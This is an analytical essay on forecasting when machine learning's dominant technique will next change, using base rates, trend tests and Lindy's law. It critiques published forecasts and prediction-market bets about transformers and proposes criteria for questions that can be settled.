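An average lag of two years reduces the 16 years after 2010 to 14 years of effective exposure. The spread of the lags doesn't matter as long as every lag is shorter than 16 years. With three transitions, the rate would be 0.21 a year instead of 0.19.

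That correction is small compared with the uncertainty from having three events, but it grows with the average lag. Doubling the average lag to four years would raise the rate to 0.25. The correction is probably too small, since the known lags leave out slow transitions that haven't finished.

A waiting period creates a similar gap. If a new driver has to lead for two years before its transition is final, nobody can yet confirm a transition to a driver that took the lead in 2025 or 2026. Whoever is counting can either include provisional transitions and use the whole window, or exclude them and close the window at the end of 2024. Excluding them while keeping the whole window makes the rate too low.

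### The six transitions as a grid

The six-transition table is now enough to calculate a rate under each dating rule. Its first three rows record deep learning's arrival in speech, images and translation. They count as one transition for the whole field because they show one driver spreading. That transition takes the earliest of the three dates, which is 2009 by first result and 2012 by either adoption or benchmark dominance. The window for each rate starts in that year, and the count excludes deep learning itself.

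A fine-grained description leaves three later drivers: the transformer, self-supervised pretraining and reinforcement-trained reasoning. A coarser one leaves only pretraining, because the transformer is a kind of deep network and reasoning models are pretrained networks with more training.

The two-year minimum probably rules out transformers trained for a single task, so the fine count by dominance drops from three transitions to two. Pretraining's missing dominance date doesn't affect the rate, because we only need to know that the transition fell inside the window, and pretrained models have clearly been dominant in language processing for years.

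Each cell gives the count, the rate per year and the exact 95% interval, without the correction for recent years.

| Level | First result, 2009–2026 | Adoption, 2012–2026 | Benchmark dominance, 2012–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 3 in 17 years: 0.18 (0.04–0.52) | 3 in 14 years: 0.21 (0.04–0.63) | 2 in 14 years: 0.14 (0.02–0.52) |
| Coarse | 1 in 17 years: 0.06 (0.001–0.33) | 1 in 14 years: 0.07 (0.002–0.40) | 1 in 14 years: 0.07 (0.002–0.40) |

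The level of description affects the rate most. Going from fine to coarse divides the rate by three under two of the dating rules and by two under the third, while changing the dating rule never changes the rate by more than a factor of 1.5. So whether deep learning began in 2010 or 2012 deserves much less of a forecaster's time than whether reasoning models are a new driver.

Chance matters more than either. All six intervals include every rate from 0.04 to 0.33 a year, or from one transition every 23 years to one every 3. People who disagree about definitions may still agree on that range.

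Two more extreme choices are possible. If all six rows count as separate events, five came after the first in 17 years, a rate of 0.29 a year. If we only distinguish deep learning from everything else, there has been no transition since 2009 and the estimated rate is zero. But the upper limit for a count of zero is 3.69 events, so 17 years without a transition are still compatible with a rate of 0.22 a year.

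### Is the rate rising?

All of these windows open around 2010. For the landmarks in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the window could equally well start at the previous entry, the multi-layer perceptron of 1967. That gives four landmarks in 59 years, or 0.07 a year, about a third of the rate since 2010. The longer window is better evidence if the true rate is constant, but if the rate has risen, including the early years makes the estimate of the current rate too low.

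The Laplace test checks this from the positions of the events. At a constant rate, events are scattered evenly over the window and their average position should be near the middle. Lindqvist (2014), in *Trend testing for NHPP*, gives the formula for n events at times S in a window of length τ:

W = (sum of the S values − nτ/2) / (τ√(n/12))

If the rate is constant, W is roughly normally distributed with a mean of zero. Large positive values suggest a rising rate. The three later landmarks came 7, 12 and 14 years into the 16-year period starting in 2010. These times add up to 33, against an expected 24, so W is 9/8, or about 1.1. Chance alone would produce a value at least this high about 13% of the time. Lindqvist gives a similar example, with three failures at 5, 12 and 17 time units in a period of 20, and finds it far from showing a trend.

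The four landmarks came 43, 50, 55 and 57 years into the 59-year period that began in 1967. This gives a W of 2.6, and the probability of a value at least that high by chance is below 1%.

A cruder test in the NIST handbook uses only the order of the gaps. It counts the pairs in which the later gap is longer. The gaps since 1967 are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years, so there are none among the six pairs. Four gaps can come in 24 orders, so if all are equally likely, this one has a probability of 4%. For the three gaps since 2010, the probability is one in six, the lowest this test can give for three gaps. The handbook's table starts at four events for the same reason.

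The tests that show a rising rate in the long list assume that whoever made it looked equally hard at every decade, which is doubtful. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber noticed that the gaps between the most notable events of the last 40,000 years seemed to shrink exponentially towards zero, and asked whether this was a by-product of how people remember the past. A companion essay, *2006* (2007), suggests that memory may give equal space to successive intervals that get exponentially longer the further back they go.

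If that is right, someone might recall one big event from the last two years, one from the four years before, one from the eight before that, and so on. The remembered rate would keep doubling towards the present even if the true rate had never changed. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) illustrates this with an acquaintance who told its author that his list of milestones should have included Facebook, which she thought as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone will remember Facebook in a thousand years.

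We can check this by using the same level of detail throughout the list and running the test again. The landmarks jump from 1967 to 2010, but Domingos's list has four changes of technique in between, at about 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000. Adding them gives eight events in 59 years, and W falls to 0.9, a value that would be exceeded by chance about one time in five. We can also make the list coarser by treating RLHF and reasoning as refinements of the transformer. That leaves only 2010 and 2017, and two events that late in the window would happen by chance about 9% of the time.

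Both repairs are rough, because Domingos's dates are rounded to decades and his list uses a different criterion from the landmarks. Still, the trend disappears when the old years are treated the same way as the recent ones, so it is poor evidence that new drivers are arriving faster. Its disappearance doesn't show that the rate is constant either, since a test on two or eight events would detect only a very steep rise.

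There are decent reasons to expect the rate to rise somewhat. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that as a field matures, advances get harder to find but more people look for them, and these effects usually leave the time between advances about the same. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, so the gaps in AI might shrink. A forecaster who finds this convincing could measure exposure in researcher-years instead of calendar years. A constant rate per researcher-year would then mean a rising rate per calendar year as their number grows, but the forecaster would also have to predict the number of researchers.

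The history of other technologies provides little evidence of a general speed-up. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that a search for sudden jumps in technological progress found no obvious increase in their frequency since 1800. Seven of the nine clear jumps since 1900 had happened by 1960.

### Choosing cases by hand or by sampling

Grace's study also shows how the choice of cases can inflate a rate. Her organisation, AI Impacts, examined 38 trends, including building height, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives. It found that 32% of them had at least one jump that clearly exceeded a century of progress at the earlier pace. But the researchers had chosen trends partly because people had suggested them as likely places to find jumps, so Grace treats 32% as an upper bound for technology in general.

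In *Added techprior database*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2020) took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, which its editors had compiled for other purposes. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had ever jumped. He found 19 technologies with a plausible jump, 13 that might have had one and 18 that probably hadn't. He rated the jump as big for 12 of the 50 technologies, or 24%.

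The list included technologies whether or not they had jumped, so 24% is an estimate of how common big jumps are. It includes condoms, roller coasters and portable gas stoves, which someone looking for breakthroughs would be unlikely to pick. With 50 cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 38%.

Sampling doesn't remove errors of judgment. One of the 12 big jumps, the transistor, was only a "maybe", and the growth of computing power per dollar barely changed around 1959, when engineers invented the type of transistor Sempere had in mind. AI Impacts had already measured eight of the technologies in his sample. He had marked seven of them as plausible big jumps, and the measurements confirmed three. Sempere himself assumed that about a third of his 12 would survive closer study. That stricter threshold alone would lower the rate from 12 in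 50, or 24%, to four in 50, or 8%.

Sempere's data also show how easy it is to undercount exposure. For 11 of the technologies with a big jump, the average wait was 88 years, counted from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. This suggests a rate of about 1% a year, but only for technologies that did eventually jump. The total should also include the years in which the other technologies were observed without a jump. If 38 of them had 150 years each, the exposure would rise from 969 years to 6,669 and the rate would fall to less than 0.2% a year. Sempere allows for this by multiplying the 1% by the share of technologies that jump.

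Neither study gives a base rate for driver transitions, because a driver can change without a jump. AI Impacts found that AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the previous trend on ImageNet, and that trend was short. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a 2008 result four years ahead of the trend stood out.

The method would work for machine learning quite easily. A researcher could draw 50 tasks at random from an archive of benchmarks, without looking at their histories, and apply the coding rule to each task's usable records. Tasks whose driver never changed would stay in the sample, and their years would count toward the total. If the 50 tasks had 15 years of records each and 30 switches between them, the rate would be 30 switches in 750 task-years, or an average of one every 25 years per task. Many of those switches would still share an origin, but the sample would include domains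 where the driver didn't change, which the lists of famous transitions leave out.

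## Using the rate in a forecast and checking claims that rest on one

Scott Alexander's May 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* goes from a list of landmarks to a forecast in a few lines, which makes it easy to check.

### Alexander's argument

The essay lists six landmarks: neural networks in the 1950s and the five dated ones counted earlier, from the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 to reasoning models in 2024. Alexander treats them as an evolutionary tree, in which all chatbots share a recent common ancestor but are very distantly related to most other descendants of the multi-layer perceptron. He then asks which ancestor AGI will share with today's models, since the answer determines how big a new paradigm the sceptics are asking for.

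Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. Sceptics usually say the field went wrong at the transformer. Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models, while Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. Alexander thinks the AGI they expect would require an advance about as big as the transformer, or at most as big as deep learning.

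When Alexander wrote, the transformer was nine years old and deep learning sixteen. Lindy's law suggests a wait of another nine years for an advance like the transformer and another sixteen for one like deep learning. He gives a 25% chance that the first arrives within three years, and the same chance that the second arrives within five. People who expect language models to reach AGI on their own often give similar timelines, so he concludes that the need for a new paradigm doesn't justify placing AGI in the indefinite future.

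### Where the 25% comes from

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, another essay on the same blog, explains Lindy's law with a geyser. Suppose a visitor reads a sign that says the geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago. An eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because the visitor would have to have arrived in the last hour of an enormous cycle. If the sign says the last eruption was ten minutes ago, another within the hour is quite likely.

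The same reasoning gives a formula. Let a be the age of the current driver and T its total life, which nobody knows yet. Someone who turns up at a random moment is equally likely to find any fraction of that life already over, so a/T could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. The rest takes three steps:

1. The driver lasts more than f further years if T is greater than a + f, which means that a/T is less than a/(a + f).
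2. Because every value of a/T between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the probability of this is a/(a + f).
3. The chance that the driver's reign ends within f years is therefore 1 − a/(a + f), or f/(a + f).

When f = a, the chance is one half, so the median remaining life equals the age. A chance of one quarter requires f = a/3, which is 3 years for an age of 9 and 5.3 years for an age of 16. These are Alexander's figures, with the second rounded down. The formula also reproduces the 22% chance given in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that a trend dating from 2019 ends within two years: 2/(7 + 2) = 0.22.

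The same formula gives a one-in-four chance that the wait will be more than three times the current age, which is 27 years for the next transformer and 48 for the next deep learning. A sceptic could quote those numbers as fairly as Alexander quotes his, but they don't contradict his claim, which is only that an early date deserves a substantial probability.

The 25% also covers any advance as big as the transformer, but AGI might need a particular one. If a forecaster thinks a new paradigm of that size has an even chance of being the one AGI requires, the chance of getting it within three years falls to about 12%. That figure doesn't include the time needed to develop it.

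### Changing the date or the event

A Lindy's law forecast depends only on the age of the current driver, so it changes with the starting date. The table applies the formula to five possible starting dates, as of May 2026.

| Latest shift counted | Age in years | 25% point | Even odds | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, from 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 16% |
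| Deep learning, from 2012 | 14 | 4.7 years | 14 years | 18% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 25% |
| RLHF and chatbots, 2022 | 4 | 1.3 years | 4 years | 43% |
| Reasoning models, September 2024 | 1.7 | 0.6 years | 1.7 years | 64% |

If the current driver's start is dated one year later, the chance of a shift reaches 25% four months sooner. A young driver gives no evidence that drivers last long, so the formula assigns a high probability to short lives. It breaks down at an age of zero, because f/(0 + f) is 1 for any positive f, which would make the next shift certain to happen immediately.

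Dating deep learning to 2010 instead of 2012 makes little difference to the forecast. Choosing reasoning models instead of the transformer makes a large difference, but it also changes what is being forecast. The 0.6 years is a wait for another advance like reasoning models, and sceptics such as LeCun would not accept such an advance as the missing paradigm. Whether reasoning models count as a new driver depends on the definitions discussed earlier.

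A forecast can also mix dating rules. Someone might measure the transformer's age from its commercial success with ChatGPT in 2022, then forecast when researchers will publish the next comparable design. That interval starts at adoption and ends at a first result, but both ends have to use the same rule.

### Research effort and time to scale up

Alexander argues that even if discoveries are getting harder, a growing number of researchers keeps the time between them about constant. He also expects AI systems to speed up the work once they contribute to it, and he calls Lindy's law a useful upper bound on the wait.

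But if advances come at a constant pace, the earlier gaps between them are also evidence, and Lindy's law doesn't use them. His list has two advances since 2010 that are at least as big as the transformer: deep learning and the transformer itself. The window starts with deep learning, so only the transformer counts towards the rate, which is one in 16 years. That gives a 17% chance of another within three years, somewhat below his 25%.

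He expects the next paradigm to scale up faster than the transformer did, because laboratories already have the computers. If someone invents one in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly train a model the size of a human brain.

Much depends here on the condition "willing to bet on it". Alexander argues in the same essay that laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling up language models still works. If so, the date of the next shift depends on when scaling stalls, and a rate per calendar year will be too high before the stall and too low just after it. He doesn't reconcile this with Lindy's law, which assumes that nobody knows anything about the timing.

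### Three models of the next shift

The constant-rate model from the previous section gives the chance of at least one transition in f years as 1 − e^(−λf), where λ is the rate per year. Three of the rates calculated so far give very different forecasts for the next three years:

- One transition in 36 years, from treating the move to deep learning as a single event since 1990, gives 8%.
- One a decade, from Domingos's list, gives 26%.
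- Three in 16 years, from Alexander's landmarks after 2010, gives 43%.

The 8% is the chance that something replaces deep learning, whereas the 43% includes additions such as RLHF, so the two figures are not interchangeable. Both are also much less certain than they look. The 43% three-year chance is based on three events in 16 years, and its 95% interval runs from 11% to 81%.

If the rate is constant, the chance of a transition doesn't depend on the time since the last one. People who say that a shift is "due" are assuming instead that transitions are regularly spaced, so the chance rises as the gap gets longer. The table compares the chance of a transition within the next three years under each assumption. In this example, regularly spaced transitions always come 8 to 12 years apart, with every length in that range equally likely.

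| Model | What it assumes | 1 year after the last | 7 years after | 9 years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy's law | The present is a random moment in an unknown lifespan | 75% | 30% | 25% |
| Constant rate, one a decade | Time since the last transition is irrelevant | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Regular spacing, 8–12 years | Gaps have similar lengths | 0% | 50% | 100% |

Nine years after a transition, the chance of another within three years is 100% under one model and 25% under a different one. A forecaster is using incompatible models if they argue both that breakthroughs are speeding up, because the last one was so recent, and that the next one is overdue.

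There is hardly any evidence that driver transitions in machine learning are regularly spaced. The gaps in Domingos's list are even because it assigns one technique to each decade. The gaps between Alexander's dated landmarks are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years, with a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 19. If transitions came at random at a constant rate, the mean and standard deviation should be about equal, while regular spacing would make the standard deviation much smaller. Uneven choice of landmarks may explain some of the standard deviation's excess over the mean.

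Lindy's law is a special case of Sevilla and Erdil's method for estimating an unknown constant rate, which adds one imaginary event to the record. If the record covers only the a years since the latest transition, their method gives a probability of exactly f/(a + f) for another transition in the next f years, the same as Lindy's law. Lindy's law is sensible when only the latest transition's date is known. With a usable list of earlier transitions, it is usually better to estimate a rate from all of them and keep Lindy's law as a check.

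### Scoring Domingos's forecast

In January 2019, Hao reported Domingos's view that the 2020s should be no different from earlier decades, so the era of deep learning might soon end. Nearly seven years of the decade have passed, and whether Domingos was right depends on how finely one distinguishes techniques.

| Definition | Leading technique of the 2010s | Leading technique of the 2020s so far | Score by October 2026 |
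|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Deep neural networks | Deep neural networks | Wrong so far |
| Middle | Networks trained for each task | Networks pretrained on general data | Right by adoption, wrong by first result |
| Fine | Networks trained for each task | Pretrained networks, then reasoning models | Right, with the latest switch still provisional |

The middle definition gives him credit for a change that was already under way. GPT and BERT came out before he spoke, although most language researchers adopted pretrained models afterwards. It also fits language better than chess or weather forecasting. The fine definition adds the provisional switch to reasoning models.

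The coarse definition is the fairest, because Hao said explicitly that the forecast was about the end of deep learning. Domingos's list also uses one label, "neural networks", for both the shallow networks of the 1960s and the deep ones of the 2010s. Pretrained transformers clearly belong under that label too.

Even so, his miss so far is weak evidence about the underlying rate. If a new technique takes over once a decade on average, at a constant rate, there is a 51% chance that none does so between the start of 2020 and October 2026. The chance that one takes over between then and the end of 2029 is about 28%. If the rate is one transition in 36 years, that chance is 9%. Lindy's law, with deep learning dated to 2010, gives about 17%.

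The bigger problem is that "may soon come to an end" has no probability, threshold or deadline, so Domingos could claim either success or failure under the same wording.

### The transformer wager

Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, made a much clearer forecast in a bet called "Is Attention All You Need?". The repository for its website, srush's *transformers-bet*, dates from 2 March 2022. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market, reproduces the proposition. Frankle wins if, on 1 January 2027, "a Transformer-like model" still holds the state of the art in most benchmarked language-processing tasks. Otherwise, Rush wins.

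These terms include a date, a field and a threshold of "most" tasks, but no named benchmarks, definition of "Transformer-like" or rule for hybrids. When someone on Manifold asked about Jamba, a hybrid model, neither Rush nor Frankle ruled on it there. Another user reported Rush's answer that mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only some of their parts, count as transformers if the experts are transformers.

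Rush himself was unsure about some borderline cases. In a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast, the interviewer asked him about diffusion, a method in which a model learns to turn noise into an image or text in small steps. Rush said he didn't know whether a diffusion model built mostly from transformer blocks would count, and that he would have to ask Frankle.

Hybrids, which combine a transformer's attention with a fixed-size summary of the text, matter more now than they did in 2022. Attention compares every piece of a text with every other, so doubling the length quadruples the comparisons. *The End of Transformers?* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025) surveys designs that avoid some or all of these comparisons. Some carry forward only the summary, while hybrids use both methods, either in alternating layers or side by side. One hybrid, MiniMax-01, uses full attention in only one layer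 out of eight.

In March 2026 the research institute Ai2 reported in *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* that hybrids, which combine layers that use attention with layers that don't, were gaining momentum across the field. *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* lists Qwen, Kimi, Granite and Nemotron among the model families that use this design. If a hybrid led most benchmarks on 1 January, Rush could point to its layers without attention and Frankle to its layers with it.

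The bet is still open, and forecasters disagree about it. Traders on Manifold gave Frankle a 64% chance in April 2026. In November 2025, a Metaculus question with the same date and nearly the same wording, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*, stood at 98%. Manifold's term, "Transformer-like", is broader than Metaculus' "transformer", so on wording alone Manifold's figure should have been higher. Doubts about how the two men will judge hybrids may explain part of the gap, and so may the small number of people betting on each site.

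Under Lindy's law, each side of the bet had about a 50% chance at the start, because the transformer was almost five years old and the bet had almost five years to run. According to a machine-written podcast summary on TubeGraph, Frankle argued that good architectures take about a generation to find, as the transformer did after the LSTM. The LSTM dates from 1997, so that is one interval of 20 years. At a constant rate of one transition in 20 years, Rush would have had about a 21% chance of winning.

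### Writing a question that can be settled

Other questions on Manifold vary in how they treat borderline cases. *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* lists four domains and the kinds of evidence that count, and it doesn't count a hybrid with transformer components as a loss of dominance. Its criteria still don't cover the case where benchmark results favour one architecture and deployed systems favour another. The market's probability stood at 16%, with only five traders.

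Manifold's *Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs we currently use* asks whether someone from 2017 would recognise the best model as an improved transformer. It classes diffusion models and state-space models, which carry a fixed-size summary of earlier text, as new architectures. What counts as recognisable is a matter of taste, so two honest judges could settle the question differently. In Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, betting had already opened when traders had to ask whether several specific designs counted.

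A question with fewer gaps might read: "On 31 December 2029, will systems other than transformers hold first place on more than half of these ten language benchmarks?" It would need rules such as these:

1. List the ten benchmarks and an ordered set of reserves in advance. If the organisers of a benchmark retire it, or the best score passes 95%, the next reserve takes its place.
2. Count a system as a transformer if at least half of the layers that pass information between parts of the text use standard attention. Attention limited to part of the text counts as standard, but cheaper approximations of the formula don't.
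3. Ignore the training method, mixture-of-experts designs and any tools the system uses.
4. If a developer hasn't published a system's architecture, use the highest-placed system whose developer has.
5. If systems tie, give first place to the one that reached the score earliest.
6. Name a judge who has no stake in the answer.

Under the second rule, MiniMax-01 is not a transformer. Someone who thinks any model with attention should count as one could forecast a second question using that definition, and the difference between the two forecasts would show how much the result depends on whether hybrids count. The fourth rule may exclude the best systems, but without it nobody could settle the question if the leading companies kept their designs secret.

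The question also has to match the rate behind the forecast. This question concerns an architecture's dominance of language processing benchmarks, so a rate that is based on first results or counts new training methods would need adjusting before it could be used.

### Should mechanisms replace base rates?

The main objection to these calculations is that new drivers have causes. Researchers need hardware, data, money and a reason to switch, and someone who understands those causes should forecast better than someone who divides events by years. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives an example from aviation. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine and then stopped rising. Someone counting the generations would have predicted another, but an engineer could have worked out that ramjets reach their limit at about 3,500 km/h, and an economist could have seen that no country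 wanted to pay for a successor.

Rush reasoned this way about his own bet. He had taken his side because he hoped a small laboratory could still invent something radically new, and he was interested in S4, an early state-space model. By October 2022 he expected to lose. He explained that companies that train very large models have to plan years ahead, which makes them reluctant to change the design. Chip makers then build hardware for the transformer because it works, which makes alternatives harder to try. He said the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing.

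These arguments have held up better so far than the even odds from Lindy's law. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a change by the deadline at 2%, while the Lindy formula still gave 12%. The forecasters could see that no rival was close to taking over most benchmarks, which no one could tell from the transformer's age.

Alexander accepts most of this. He says the best way to predict a trend is to understand what produces it, as epidemiologists do when they know how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. In his view, AI forecasters understand some causes, such as the cost of data centres, but not how long researchers can keep finding new sources of data or why scaling works. He treats Lindy's law as the default for people who have no model, and asks anyone who predicts an end to the trend to present a model or accept the default.

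He supports this with forecasts that predicted a levelling-off too early, including repeated United Nations projections of birth rates and official projections of solar power. These are a useful warning against trusting a plausible story about why a trend must soon slow. But he collected them as a "hall of fame" of mistakes, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. A collection of correct forecasts of a levelling-off would include the airspeed record. The default also depends on the start date. He measures AI progress from 2019, but starting from the April 2024 speed-up that Epoch AI found would raise the chance of a change within two years from 22% to about 50%.

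A forecaster can start from the base rate and adjust it for what is known about causes. Suppose the base rate gives a 26% chance of a shift within three years, or odds of 0.35 to 1. Several laboratories then move staff to a new architecture, and the forecaster judges this twice as likely if a shift is coming as if one isn't. The odds double to 0.70 to 1, a probability of 41%. Other people can dispute a stated factor of two more easily than a general claim that this time is different. Knowledge of current systems should probably dominate when the deadline is a few months away, but the base rate deserves more weight for a deadline in the 2030s, because nobody knows much about the causes that far ahead.

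### Checking someone else's rate

Most errors in published rates come to light if the reader asks these questions:

1. Do the listed events match the event in the forecast, or does the list include additions, funding changes or predictions?
2. Does the list use equally fine categories for the distant past and for recent years?
3. Does the rate apply to the whole field, to one domain or to any of several domains?
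4. Do all the dates follow one rule, and does the forecast use the same rule?
5. Does the window run to the present, and does the rate leave out an event that the author used to choose the start?
6. How much does the forecast change if one disputed event drops out or one date moves by two years?
7. Does the forecast assume Lindy's law, a constant rate or regular spacing, and is there any evidence for that choice?
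8. What would count as being wrong, by what date, and who would decide?
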